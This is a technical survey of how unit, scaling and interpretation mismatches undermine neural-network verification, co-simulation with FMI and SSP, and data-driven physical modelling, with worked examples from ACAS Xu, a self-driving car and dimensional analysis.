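*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for linking a specification in real-world units to one over the network's normalised inputs. Its example is a self-driving car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a changing crosswind. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of up to 0.25 metres. At each time step, a network takes the current and previous readings and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

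They split the proof into three lemmas:

1. Any controller that meets a condition Φ, stated in physical quantities, keeps the car on the road.
2. If a network meets a condition Ξ on its scaled inputs and outputs, then the network and its scaling together meet Φ.
3. The trained network meets Ξ.

In symbols, these are

∀h. Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h))

∀g. Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)

Ξ(f)

Here Ψ means that the car stays on the road, s is the rest of the system and f is the trained network. The function e scales the inputs and u converts the outputs back.

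A proof assistant is well suited to the first lemma and a network verifier to the third, but neither is good at the second. Verifiers can't handle all the code that scaling may involve, and using a proof assistant would mean writing out Ξ by hand, perhaps for tens of thousands of inputs. Engineers therefore tend to write the specification separately for the training software, the verifier and the proof assistant, and judge informally that the three versions agree.

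For the car, Φ applies when the current reading x and the previous reading y are both within 3.25 metres of the centre, which is half the road's width plus the sensor error. It requires the network's output c to satisfy

−1.25 < c + 2x − y < 1.25

(A dimension checker would reject this formula for adding a velocity to a position. It works only because each step lasts one unit of time.)

The scaling maps the range from −4 to 4 metres onto the range from 0 to 1, so x₀ = (x + 4)/8 and the limits of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625. The output is not scaled. Substituting x = 8x₀ − 4 and y = 8x₁ − 4 gives the condition for Ξ:

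2.75 < c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25

Suppose someone scaled the input limits but kept the original formula. When both readings are 3 metres, at the edge of the road, the correct condition requires c to be between −4.25 and −1.75, which pushes the car back towards the centre. Both scaled readings are 0.875, and the original formula then allows any c from −2.125 to 0.375, which includes 0, so a controller that did nothing there would pass.

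### Two copies of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. Its decision tables take up gigabytes, so researchers trained small networks to approximate them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of 45 such networks, which have since become a standard test for verifiers.

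Each network covers one previous advisory and one value of τ, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It returns a score for each of the five advisories, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

According to MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, two versions of these networks are in circulation. One takes feet, radians and feet per second. The other, which the annual verification competition VNN-COMP uses, expects scaled inputs and returns scaled scores. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Its limits look quite different in the two versions:

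| Quantity | μ | σ | Limit in original units | Scaled limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, in feet | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | At least 55,947.691 | At least 0.6 |
| Drone's speed, in feet per second | 650 | 1,100 | At least 1,145 | At least 0.45 |
| Other aircraft's speed, in feet per second | 600 | 1,200 | At most 60 | At most −0.45 |
| Score for "clear of conflict" | 7.52 | 373.95 | At most 1,500 | At most 3.991 |

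The limit of 55,947.691 feet is exactly 19,791.091 + 0.6 × 60,261, so somebody probably chose the normalised value 0.6 and then converted it to feet.

Now suppose someone scales the inputs correctly but checks the scaled network's output against 1,500. In original units, that limit is

1,500 × 373.95 + 7.52 ≈ 560,932

which is about 374 times too high. A network could exceed the intended limit hundreds of times over and still pass.

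If someone forgot to scale the inputs, a distance of 55,947.691 would correspond to about 3.4 billion feet in the scaled network, so the proof would concern an aircraft more than twice as far away as the Moon. If someone instead gave the scaled limits to the network that takes feet, the other aircraft would be seven or eight inches away and flying at a negative speed.

Scaling can also reverse a comparison between two inputs. A drone flying at 100 feet per second has a scaled speed of −0.5, while another aircraft at 90 feet per second has −0.425. The slower aircraft has the larger scaled speed because the two speeds have different scaling constants.

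Unit types could catch many of these scaling mistakes, but they would miss a swap of the two speeds or a change of sign. MathWorks multiplies the scores by −1 because its software treats the highest score as the best, so property 1 then requires the score to be at least −1,500. To reuse another team's verifier settings, MathWorks also had to change one from "max" to "min".

Conflicting documentation can even lead a user to choose the wrong network. MathWorks states that the two numbers in each file name represent τ and then the previous advisory, but its own example uses the opposite order, as does VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*. Someone who followed the stated order would take network 3_2 to be for τ = 5 seconds after a weak left turn, when it is for τ = 1 second after a weak right turn.

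### Putting the scaling into the network

CAISAR, a verification platform from the French research institute CEA-List, lets users write properties in original units (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025, *The CAISAR Platform*). The user states property 1 in feet and adds the scaling formulas. CAISAR then builds a larger network that takes inputs in feet, scales them, runs the original network and converts the score back. The verifier can check this larger network directly against the limit of 1,500.

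Alberti and colleagues tried this on the ten standard ACAS Xu properties with several verifiers:

| Verifier | Properties settled with scaled limits | Properties settled in original units |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 10 | 7, with the same answers; it crashed on the other 3 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 2, with the same answers; it ran out of time on the rest |
| Marabou | 7 | None, because it does not support an operation that CAISAR adds |
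| maraboupy, Marabou's Python version | 8, including 1 wrong answer | 4, all wrong |

The wrong answers were all false counterexamples. An engineer can detect these by running the network on them, but a false proof would be harder to notice. Alberti and colleagues suspect that rounding caused at least one of the wrong answers, since CAISAR writes its specifications with more digits of precision than the networks use.

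Much of the slowdown comes from the way CAISAR splits the input into separate numbers, whereas verifiers are optimised for large blocks of them. An alternative is to fold the scaling into the network's first layer, which multiplies each input by a weight w:

w × (x − μ)/σ = (w/σ) × x − wμ/σ

Changing the weights and constants in this way gives a network that takes feet and is no larger than the original.

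With either method, someone still has to supply the right constants. One version of CAISAR's code uses 19,791.0 feet as μ for the distance, about an inch less than MathWorks' figure. That difference is harmless, but with a seriously wrong constant, the verifier would check a different network from the one in use. Deploying the same file that the verifier checked, with the scaling inside it, would remove this risk. A wrong constant would then affect the real system too, where ordinary tests could reveal it.

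### One specification for several tools

Vehicle, the language that Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues developed, translates the property and leaves the network unchanged. The user writes the requirement in metres, along with the scaling function. Vehicle's compiler then replaces the physical variables with scaled ones, as in the car calculation above, and sends the result to Marabou. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres.

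Vehicle generates both a training objective that penalises violations and a statement for a proof assistant from the same specification. An expert on cars can therefore review the requirement without knowing how the network scales its inputs. Daggitt and colleagues give machine-checked proofs that the translations for training and verification are correct, but they give no such proof for the translation to proof assistants. Vehicle can send only linear conditions to Marabou and reports an error for anything else.

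In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) extended Vehicle from Agda to three more proof assistants: Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. They proved in all four that the car never leaves the road. Supporting each proof assistant took fewer than 1,000 lines of code in Vehicle's compiler, compared with about 64,000 for the connections to training and verification tools.

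The proof assistant takes the verified property as an assumption and does not check the network itself, so users have to trust Vehicle and Marabou. For Agda and Rocq, Vehicle stores a hash of the network file so it can detect if someone has retrained the network since verification. The Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions do not have this safeguard yet.

Vehicle's types record how many numbers a network takes, but not their units. The missing units matter in the team's other example, a simulated device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Its inputs are the drug's concentration in the patient's blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, all with the type "real number". The permitted temperatures range from 36.5 to 40, evidently in degrees Celsius.

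A mismatch in the concentration would be more dangerous. As with blood glucose, laboratories use different units for vancomycin, and 30 milligrams per litre is about 21 micromoles per litre. If the specification assumed milligrams per litre and the hospital supplied micromoles per litre, the device would underestimate the concentration by almost a third. It could then let the concentration rise above the safe level despite the proof.

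### Types for numbers but not for units

VNN-LIB is the common language for specifying properties to verifiers. Its first version had no formal definition, and different tools implemented incompatible variants. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the new version a formal syntax, a type system and a semantics that defines the exact mathematical meaning of each property. The paper also formalises the standard in Agda to check that it is consistent.

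In the new version, an author could declare a network with five inputs and five outputs like this:

```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X float32 [1,5])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,5]))
```

The label `float32` means that the values are 32-bit floating-point numbers, and `[1,5]` means one row of five values. The type checker rejects a reference to a sixth input or a comparison between a floating-point number and an integer.

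VNN-LIB 2.0 does not represent units, so its type checker would accept a specification that adds the distance to a speed. Both versions of an ACAS Xu network would fit the declaration above, so the type checker would accept either version with either set of limits. Descriptive names would not help, because VNN-LIB matches inputs to the network by their order. Roy and colleagues chose this so that properties still work when someone exports the network again with different names.

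Leaving units out is reasonable for a language that other tools are supposed to generate. Units would be more useful in Vehicle or CAISAR, where people write the physical requirement, but neither has built-in unit types.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

The numeric types in VNN-LIB 2.0 address a related mismatch. Many verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the computer that runs it uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so a network that calculated (x + 1) − x would return 0 for x = 16,777,216, even though a proof over the real numbers would correctly show that the result is always 1.

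Rounding errors are usually much smaller than this, but they matter when an output is close to its limit. They also grow when engineers store a network at low precision to save memory. According to Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, some networks use as few as 4 bits per number, which allows only 16 different values.

In VNN-LIB 2.0, an author who declares the inputs and outputs as `float32` asks for an answer that accounts for rounding. Declaring them as `real` lets the verifier ignore rounding, and Roy and colleagues warn that the result may be wrong for the network as it actually runs. The declaration makes the author's choice visible but does not remove the mismatch. A safety margin can help, as it does with sampling. If rounding never changes the output by more than ε, a real-number proof that the output stays below c − ε also shows that the computed output stays below c.

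### Do the ACAS Xu tables contradict the networks?

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked the ten standard properties on the original tables instead of the networks. They converted the five tables, one for each previous advisory, into compact diagrams that give exactly the same advice. Several properties failed, including some that verifiers had proved on the networks. Boniol and colleagues confirmed the failures in the tables but did not determine the cause.

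A comparison with the definitions and results in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, and with Alberti and colleagues' results for properties 7 and 8, suggests several causes:

| Property | Previous advisories it covers | Result in the tables | Result on the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 if the other aircraft is distant and slow | All | Fails for three of the five | Holds on all 45 |
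| 2: "Clear of conflict" is not the worst option in the same situation | All | Fails for the same three | Fails on 39 |
| 5: Strong right if an aircraft is close and approaching from the left | Clear of conflict | Holds there but fails after a weak or strong right | Holds |
| 7: No strong turn if vertical separation is large | Clear of conflict | Holds there but fails after a weak left or right | Fails |
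| 8: "Clear of conflict" or weak left if vertical separation is large | Weak left | Holds | Fails |

Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, but the diagrams store only the winning advice, so Boniol and colleagues must have tested something else under the same names. They don't say what. The two properties apply to the same situations and have identical results in all five tables, which would make sense if both had been replaced by the same simpler requirement, such as "advise clear of conflict". Property 2 also fails on most of the networks, so its failure in the tables is not a contradiction, whichever requirement was tested.

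In the tables, property 5 fails only when the previous advisory is one that the property was never meant to cover. So the apparent contradictions for properties 1 and 5 are probably due to interpretation.

Approximation is a better explanation for the failures of properties 7 and 8, which hold in the tables where they apply but not on the networks. There is other evidence that the networks are imperfect copies of the tables. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables. Where the tables advised a turn, the networks gave the same advice only 57 to 70 per cent of the time.

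Some of these differences may arise because the networks and the tables come from different versions of ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues described their networks as an early prototype in 2017, and the title of *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) uses the same term. The standard that Boniol and colleagues cite for the tables dates from December 2020. The tables also have ten values of τ, while the networks have nine.

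The original tables contain scores, so researchers could test property 1 on them as Katz and colleagues intended. They would first have to establish that a score of 1,500 means the same thing in both versions.

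## What goes wrong when separately built simulations are connected?

One company may simulate a car's engine and another its gearbox. Engineers then connect the two programs so they exchange values as they run, which is called co-simulation. At every connection in the combined world model, the two developers may have interpreted a variable differently.

Most tools package such models with the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), a standard from the Modelica Association. More than 230 tools support it, according to the association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification*. But *Semantic Adaptation for FMI Co-simulation with Hierarchical Simulators* (Gomes, Meyers and colleagues, 2017) points out that FMI gives models a uniform way to communicate without specifying how to interpret their inputs and outputs.

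### What a model file declares

An FMI model is a zip file that contains program code and a description of each variable. Most of the entries that would help to fix a variable's interpretation are optional:

| Entry | Content | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and type | For example, `outletPressure`, a 64-bit floating-point number | Yes |
| Unit | Exponents of the SI base units and the radian, with a factor and an offset | No |
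| Quantity | A name such as "Energy", from no standard list | No |
| Relative quantity | Whether the value is a difference, so that offsets don't apply | No |
| Minimum and maximum | The range in which the model is designed to operate | No |
| Unit of time | One for the whole model | No; seconds by default |

The importing tool, which connects the models and runs them, may ignore the units completely.

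To convert a value to SI base units, a tool multiplies it by the factor and adds the offset. FMI also has display units, whose formula converts in the opposite direction, so "offset" has two meanings within the same standard, as it does across unit vocabularies.

### From bar to pascal

Suppose a pump model outputs a pressure in bar and a pipe model expects pascals. A specification limits the pressure in the pipe to 600,000 pascals, or 6 bar, but the pump delivers 9 bar. What the pipe model receives depends on the declarations and on the tool:

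| Units declared | What the tool does | Pipe model's input |
|---|---|---|
| By neither model, or by only one | Copies the number | 9 |
| By both | Converts the value | 900,000 |
| By both | Reports an error | None |
| By both, but the tool ignores units | Copies the number | 9 |

The conversion solves

100,000 × 9 = 1 × p

where 100,000 and 1 are the factors for bar and pascal. If the tool copies the number instead, the simulated pipe is at 9 pascals and easily meets the specification, while the real pipe would be at one and a half times its limit.

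FMI also has the tool copy the number when only one model declares a unit, although the missing declaration could have prompted a warning. Some tools guess the missing unit instead. According to Ansys' *Unit Conversions*, its coupling software assumes SI units when a user specifies none, so it would treat the pump's 9 as 9 pascals.

Incomplete unit declarations can be worse for a user than none. In a bug report to OpenModelica, an open-source modelling tool, a user said that an exported model failed to load in another program because its variables used the unit "A" (ampere) without defining it. Deleting every unit from the file solved the problem. The developers later fixed the export, but the incident shows why someone in a hurry might remove the information that a unit check needs.

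A companion standard, the Modelica Association's *System Structure and Parameterization Standard* (2026), or SSP, describes which output feeds which input. It also makes units optional and lets tools choose whether to convert between them. An engineer can give a connection its own factor and offset, which the tool applies after any unit conversion.

The same file can produce different values in two tools that both comply with the standard. Suppose an engineer's tool doesn't convert units, so the engineer adds a factor of 100,000 to the pump's connection to convert bar to pascals. The pump's 9 bar correctly reaches the pipe model as 900,000 pascals. A colleague then opens the file in a tool that does convert units. It converts 9 bar to 900,000 pascals, then applies the factor as well, giving 90 billion pascals. The engineer could have prevented this with the `suppressUnitConversion` setting.

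### Two pressures in bar

Gauge pressure is measured relative to the surrounding air, while absolute pressure is measured relative to a vacuum. Suppose the pump model outputs a gauge pressure of 5.5 bar, but the pipe model and its limit of 6 bar use absolute pressure. Both pressures are declared in bar, so the tool copies 5.5 and the specification appears to hold. The absolute pressure is about 5.5 + 1.01 = 6.51 bar, which is above the limit.

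FMI can express this difference if the pump's author defines "bar gauge" as a separate unit, with a factor of 100,000 and an offset of 101,325 pascals, the standard air pressure at sea level. A tool that converts units would then give the right answer at sea level, but at an altitude of 2,000 metres, where air pressure is about 0.8 bar, its result would be about 0.2 bar too high.

The pump's author might instead mark the gauge pressure as a relative quantity. FMI requires both variables to have the same setting, but it states this rule for connections that need a unit conversion. A bar-to-bar connection doesn't need one, so a tool could reasonably skip the check.

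The quantity entry could hold "gauge pressure", but without standard names a tool can't determine whether "pressure" in the other model means the same thing. The Modelica Association notes that solving this problem for torque and energy would require standard quantity names.

One solution would be a link to a shared vocabulary. SSP, in its version of May 2026, allows annotations on a connection point, and these could link to a QUDT quantity kind or a standard name from climate science. But the core standard defines no annotation for this purpose, so two tools would first have to agree on one. The OPC Foundation's *Quantities and Units model*, for industrial data, is more specific. A quantity can carry labels with web addresses that explain them, such as "RMS" for a root-mean-square voltage. A "gauge" label could work the same way.

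### Inputs held between steps

Connected models agree only at the moments when they exchange values. Between exchanges, most FMI models treat their inputs as constant, according to Gomes and colleagues.

A mass on a frictionless spring shows how much this can matter. One model contains the mass and receives the spring's force. The other contains the spring and receives the mass's velocity. They exchange values every H seconds. If x is the spring's extension, v the velocity, k the spring's stiffness and m the mass, then

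x_next = x + Hv

v_next = v − H(k/m)x

Each model solves its own equation exactly for a constant input. But substituting both results into the formula for the total energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², gives

E_next = (1 + H²k/m) × E

With k/m = 1 per second squared and H = 0.1 seconds, the energy grows by 1 per cent at every step and reaches 2.7 times its original value after ten seconds. A real spring would gain no energy. Exchanging values every 0.01 seconds reduces the gain over the same period to about 10 per cent. *On meeting Energy Balance Errors in Cosimulations* (2017) describes how such errors add up over time and often ruin a simulation.

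If each model instead uses the value that the other will have at the end of the step, the energy shrinks by the same factor at each step and falls to 37 per cent after ten seconds. This is the more dangerous error if a specification limits how far the mass may swing, because the simulation understates the motion. An input's time base therefore includes whether its value belongs to the start or the end of a step.

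Using values from the end of the step also requires the tool to repeat the step until the models' values agree, so each model must be able to return to an earlier state. FMI makes this ability optional, and *MISSILES* (2022) reports that co-simulation models very rarely have it.

A tool can also extrapolate an input from its recent trend, which usually helps with smooth signals but can fail badly when a signal changes suddenly. If a voltage drops from 230 to 50 volts in one step, a straight line through those values predicts −130 volts at the next. *Co-simulation* (2017), a survey of the field, describes a power-grid simulator that extrapolated with cubic curves. The simulator's developers recognised that a fault in the line would produce very steep slopes and wreck the simulation.

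### Events between steps

Suppose the pump should switch off when the pressure in the pipe reaches 6 bar, the pressure rises by 2 bar per second, and the models exchange values every half second. If the pressure reaches 6 bar just after an exchange, the pump model doesn't receive a value of 6 bar or more until the pressure is almost 7 bar. A brief spike between exchanges may never reach the pump model, much as samples can miss a violation of a temporal-logic formula.

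FMI 3.0, released in 2022, lets a model stop partway through a step when an event occurs, so the tool can inform the other models. According to OpenModelica's *Functional Mock-up Interface* documentation, models exported from OpenModelica search for the exact time of an event within the step. In the new mode, they stop at that time; otherwise, they handle the event internally and continue. When one model stops, others may already have run past that time. The tool can set them back if they can restore an earlier state, as the Modelica Association's *fmi profiles* describes, but that ability, which repeating a step also requires, is optional.

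Rounding can also change the order of events. Computers usually store times as floating-point numbers, in which 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 gives 0.30000000000000004 instead of 0.3. If a sensor model adds 0.1 seconds for each reading and a controller acts at 0.3 seconds, the third reading arrives just after the controller acts. The controller therefore uses the second reading, which is a tenth of a second old.

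Treating nearly equal times as equal doesn't fully solve this. Cremona, Lohstroh and colleagues give an example in *Hybrid co-simulation*: with a tolerance of 0.1 microseconds, events at 3.60 and 3.67 microseconds count as simultaneous, and so do events at 3.67 and 3.74, but events at 3.60 and 3.74 do not.

Cremona and colleagues propose counting time in whole multiples of an agreed unit, such as a microsecond. Three tenths of a second is then exactly 300,000 microseconds, however a model calculates it. They also use "superdense" time, which adds a counter that orders events at the same instant. FMI 3.0 has this counter, and *MOSAIK 3.0* (2024) describes it in another co-simulation tool. FMI 3.0 also lets some models define a clock's ticks with ratios of whole numbers, but it still passes a simulation's start and stop times as floating-point numbers.

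Models may use different units of time. SSP leaves each tool to handle the difference, so a model that counts hours could receive a time step of 1 from a model that counts seconds.

### Into or out of a component

A flow needs a sign convention. If the pump's author counts flow out of the pump as positive and the pipe's author counts flow into the pipe as positive, the tool can copy the number. If both count outward flow as positive, the tool has to reverse the sign. Otherwise, a pump that sends 3 kilograms of water per second into the pipe would appear to draw 3 kilograms per second out of it, and the pipe's water balance would be wrong by 6 kilograms per second.

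FMI 3.0 lets authors label each flow "inflow" or "outflow" so the tool can determine when to reverse the sign. The labels are optional, any tool may ignore them, and they don't cover quantities with a direction in space, such as forces.

Gomes and colleagues encountered several kinds of mismatch in a simulated car window that should retract when it hits something. They built it from five models: the controller, the motor, the window, an obstacle and the people pressing the buttons. A single model of the whole system detected the obstacle after about 2.5 seconds and lowered the window for one second. The five separate models were incompatible and could not reproduce this behaviour when connected directly.

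The window model gave its height in centimetres, but the obstacle model took height in metres and began to resist at a value such as 0.45 m. Without a conversion, the window would hit the obstacle after rising less than half a centimetre. The window's reaction torque also had the opposite sign from the one used in the motor model, so the obstacle would have seemed to help the motor.

Other corrections concerned timing. The window and obstacle models had to exchange values ten times as often as the rest to keep the calculation from diverging, and the controller had to run at the moment the motor's current crossed a threshold. Gomes and colleagues put each correction in a wrapper around the original model. The wrapped model is also an FMI model, so an engineer can correct a supplier's model without seeing or changing its code.

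### Interface contracts

A more general remedy is to write an interface contract for each component before connecting it. The contract consists of an assumption A about the component's inputs and a guarantee G about its outputs. The component satisfies the contract if G holds whenever A does.

When component 1 feeds component 2, the connection is safe if the first guarantee implies the second assumption:

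G₁ ⇒ A₂

A new component with contract (A′, G′) can replace an old one with contract (A, G) if

A ⇒ A′ and (A ∧ G′) ⇒ G

A replacement component must work wherever the old one did and guarantee at least as much there. If the old pump needed a supply of 220 to 240 volts and delivered 1 to 6 bar, a pump that accepts 200 to 250 volts and delivers 2 to 5 bar can replace it, but one that delivers up to 7 bar can't.

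If these formulas contain numbers without units, the check can still miss a unit mismatch. Suppose the pump guarantees a pressure from 1 to 6, meaning bar, and the pipe assumes at most 800,000, meaning pascals. Every number from 1 to 6 is below 800,000, so the check passes.

A lower bound can expose a unit mismatch even if nobody declares a unit. If the pipe also assumes an absolute pressure of at least 90,000 pascals, the pump's range of 1 to 6 fails the check. A lower bound can also expose confusion between gauge and absolute pressure. A pump that guarantees 0 to 5.5 bar gauge fails against a pipe that assumes at least 0.9 bar absolute, although both use bar. Ranges are less useful when the two interpretations give similar numbers, as with yards and metres.

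SimCheck, which Pritam Roy and Natarajan Shankar presented in 2010, applies this kind of check to Simulink diagrams. The user annotates block inputs and outputs with dimensions or units, ranges and relations between signals. SimCheck turns the annotations into formulas and passes them to an automated solver. To check a connection, the solver in effect looks for a value that satisfies G₁ but violates A₂. For the pump and the improved pipe contract, it could return a pressure of 1, which gives the engineer a specific example of the mismatch. If no such value exists, the connection is safe with respect to the annotated properties.

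Later tools extended contracts to behaviour over time. CoCoSim, from researchers at NASA and elsewhere, can check whether a Simulink model meets a requirement such as "the pump stays off for 20 seconds after an alarm". Simulink can now convert units automatically, but MathWorks' *Converting Units* lists exceptions, including integer signals and buses, which bundle several signals into one connection.

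SSP supports a simpler kind of contract. A system designer can specify a component's inputs, outputs and units before the component exists, and send this template to its builder. The template's standard fields don't include ranges. FMI does include them but describes only one model at a time, so a contract checker for connected models would need to combine the two.

Mars Climate Orbiter's interface specification was also a contract, and the faulty program violated the guarantee it was supposed to meet. Comparing the contracts would not have revealed the violation, because they agreed. Someone also has to check that each component meets its contract, which is difficult when a supplier delivers only compiled code to protect its intellectual property. The engineer who connects the models can at least have the tool check that each value is within its declared range at every exchange.

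## Can dimensional analysis improve a world model learned from data?

A dimension check can reject a formula in a hand-written world model. When a computer has to learn the formula from data, the same check can reduce how much it must learn, because it excludes most candidate formulas before training. But the check applies only to variables with known dimensions, and the internal variables of many neural networks have no physical dimensions.

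### The Buckingham pi theorem

Suppose a world model has to predict a car's stopping distance d from its speed v and its deceleration a. The dimensions of the three quantities form the columns of a matrix D:

| | d | v | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Time | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The Buckingham pi theorem, which Edgar Buckingham published in 1914, concerns any equation between n quantities that holds in every system of units. One can always rewrite such an equation in terms of dimensionless groups, which are products of powers of the quantities in which the dimensions cancel. The number of independent groups is

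n − rank(D)

where the rank is the number of linearly independent columns. Here the column for a is twice the column for v minus the column for d, so only two columns are independent, and there is 3 − 2 = 1 group.

To find the group, let p, q and r be the exponents of d, v and a. The lengths cancel if p + q + r = 0 and the times cancel if −q − 2r = 0. Choosing r = 1 gives q = −2 and p = 1, so the group is da/v². Any other solution is a power of this one. An equation with only one group in it can only fix the group's value, so

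d = C × v²/a

for some constant C. Without dimensional analysis, a learner would have to find a function of two variables, perhaps from a hundred braking tests at different speeds and decelerations. With it, one test is enough in principle. If a car stops from 20 m/s in 40 metres while braking at 5 m/s², then C = 40 × 5/20² = 0.5.

Dimensional analysis cannot supply the 1/2, just as it cannot supply the 2π in the pendulum formula. The 1/2 appears because a car braking steadily to a stop averages half its initial speed.

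The formula uses the rank because the number of base units can exceed the number of independent dimensions. *Dimensionless machine learning* (Villar, Yao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three speeds, which involve both metres and seconds but have only one independent dimension. They therefore form two groups, such as v₁/v₃ and v₂/v₃. With two or more groups, the learner still has to find a function, though one with fewer variables. *Dimensionally Consistent Learning with Buckingham Pi* (Bakarji, Callaham and colleagues, 2022) points out that the theorem gives no information about that function.

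### Training on dimensionless groups

The simplest way to use the theorem is to convert a learner's inputs into dimensionless groups. In Villar and colleagues' method, a program finds these groups from the inputs' dimensions, and any ordinary learning method then uses the groups to predict a dimensionless number. The program multiplies this number by a combination of inputs that has the dimension of the answer, such as v²/a for a distance. If the inputs' units change consistently, the prediction changes to match, as the output of a program that passes a unit type check would.

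The first task was to recover the formula for the energy of a weight swinging on a spring. The rules allowed 187,500 products of the inputs as possible terms, but only 286 of them were dimensionless. Using those 286, the learner found the exact formula, in one case from only 128 examples. The full set was too large to test, but adding just 500 randomly chosen, dimensionally inconsistent terms made the learner fail.

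In a second experiment, neural networks learned to predict the motion of two such pendulums joined together, from 30,000 examples. The table gives the average relative error:

| Test data | Ordinary inputs | Dimensionless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| All quantities that involve mass rescaled by a factor of 3 to 7 | 0.367 | 0.009 |
| Masses, springs and lengths from a wider range | 0.189 | 0.044 |

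Dimensionless inputs made no real difference on familiar data. The large gain in the second row is almost guaranteed, because the rescaling amounts to changing the unit of mass. The third row is better evidence that the method helps with new situations.

These results date from 2022. In *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*, Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can instead be repaired after training. Their model predicted the force on a body in a fluid, using 260 terms, of which only 10 had consistent units. When tested in the same units as the training data, it had an error of 0.016. When they changed the base units by random factors of up to ten, the average error rose to about 10¹³, though it varied enormously between runs. Training on data in mixed units helped only when the test units were within the range used in training.

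Deleting the 250 inconsistent terms from the trained model made its error the same in all units, but raised it to 0.08, five times the original error. Using data to find the closest consistent model instead gave an error of about 0.01. Training a new model on the 10 consistent terms gave an error of 0.005 in any units.

None of these methods corrects a unit mismatch in a single input. If a car's speed is entered as 72 kilometres per hour and its deceleration as 5 metres per second squared, the formula d = v²/2a gives 72²/10 = 518 metres instead of 40, so Villar and colleagues require all inputs to be in one coherent system of units. Anyone who knows the units of the inputs can convert them to those of the training data. These methods are therefore probably most useful for predicting the behaviour of systems that are larger, heavier or faster than those in the training data.

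### Discovering groups and formulas

The theorem fixes the number of groups but leaves a choice of which to use. Suppose the stopping distance includes the distance the car covers during the driver's reaction time t. There are then four quantities and two groups. One could use da/v² and at/v, which are related by a straight line:

da/v² = 1/2 + at/v

One could equally use d/(vt) and at/v, but their relation is a curve, which is harder to learn from a few tests.

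Bakarji and colleagues let the data decide, by searching for the groups that give the best predictions. They developed three methods:

- A neural network takes the logarithms of its inputs, so that the weights in its first layer become the exponents of the groups. A penalty discourages groups that are not dimensionless. From 3,000 simulations of a bead on a spinning hoop, it found the exponents 1.000, 1.990 and −0.997 where the textbook group has 1, 2 and −1.
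- A curve-fitting method considers only dimensionless groups. From 100 points in a simulated flow over a plate, it found exponents within 0.01 of the correct values of ±1/2.
- A third method looks for a short differential equation with groups as its coefficients. It identified the group that determines when a fluid heated from below starts to circulate, and put the threshold at 1,878, compared with about 1,875 in the simulation.

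All three problems had known answers. With some settings, the neural network returned a mixture of several dimensionless groups. *The Algebra of Units* (2026) searches for whole-number exponents, which avoids values such as 1.990. On 16,000 synthetic measurements of a compressor, with five variables and two base dimensions, its method recovered all three groups and predicted performance with an average error below 0.01 per cent.

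Other programs search for a complete formula, a task known as symbolic regression. AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, uses dimensional analysis to reduce the number of variables before it searches. *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (2023) presents PhySO, which keeps the original variables and uses their units to guide each step. A neural network writes a formula one symbol at a time and may choose only symbols that can lead to balanced units. For example, if the formula must give a distance and begins with "v ×", where v is a velocity, the rest must be a time. The network could therefore write v/a, where a is an acceleration, but not a alone. According to *Physical Symbolic Optimization* (2023), this approach was better than the leading alternatives at recovering exact formulas when all the units were known.

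Work in 2026 has made the constraint easier to apply. *DISCOVER* (2026) uses an existing Python library for units to discard inconsistent formulas during the search. *InsightSR* (2026) has a language model infer any missing dimensions from a description of the problem, but a wrong guess can exclude the right formula. If the language model mistook the acceleration a for a speed like v, no product of powers of v and a would be a distance, and the search could never reach v²/2a. *SymbolicLM* (2026) has a language model write the formula itself and includes the rules of dimensional consistency in its instructions. Instructions do not guarantee consistent formulas, but a dimension checker could test each one.

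### Controllers that work at another scale

Dimensionless groups can also help a trained controller work on a different machine. Girard (2023) showed in *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem* that a policy transfers exactly between two systems if every group that describes them has the same value in both. The user only has to rescale the policy's inputs and outputs.

Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025), in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, tested this on a real pendulum with a motor. They trained a policy in simulation for a mass m of 1.07 kg on an arm of length l = 0.37 metres, with a maximum torque of 1.6 newton metres. The maximum torque divided by mgl, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, is 0.41. A pendulum with a mass of 1.73 kg, an arm of 0.44 metres and a maximum torque of 3.1 newton metres has almost the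 same ratio. To use the old policy on this second pendulum, a program multiplies the measured angular speed by 1.09 before passing it to the policy, and multiplies the policy's torque by 1.92. Without this scaling, the motor would apply about half the torque it should.

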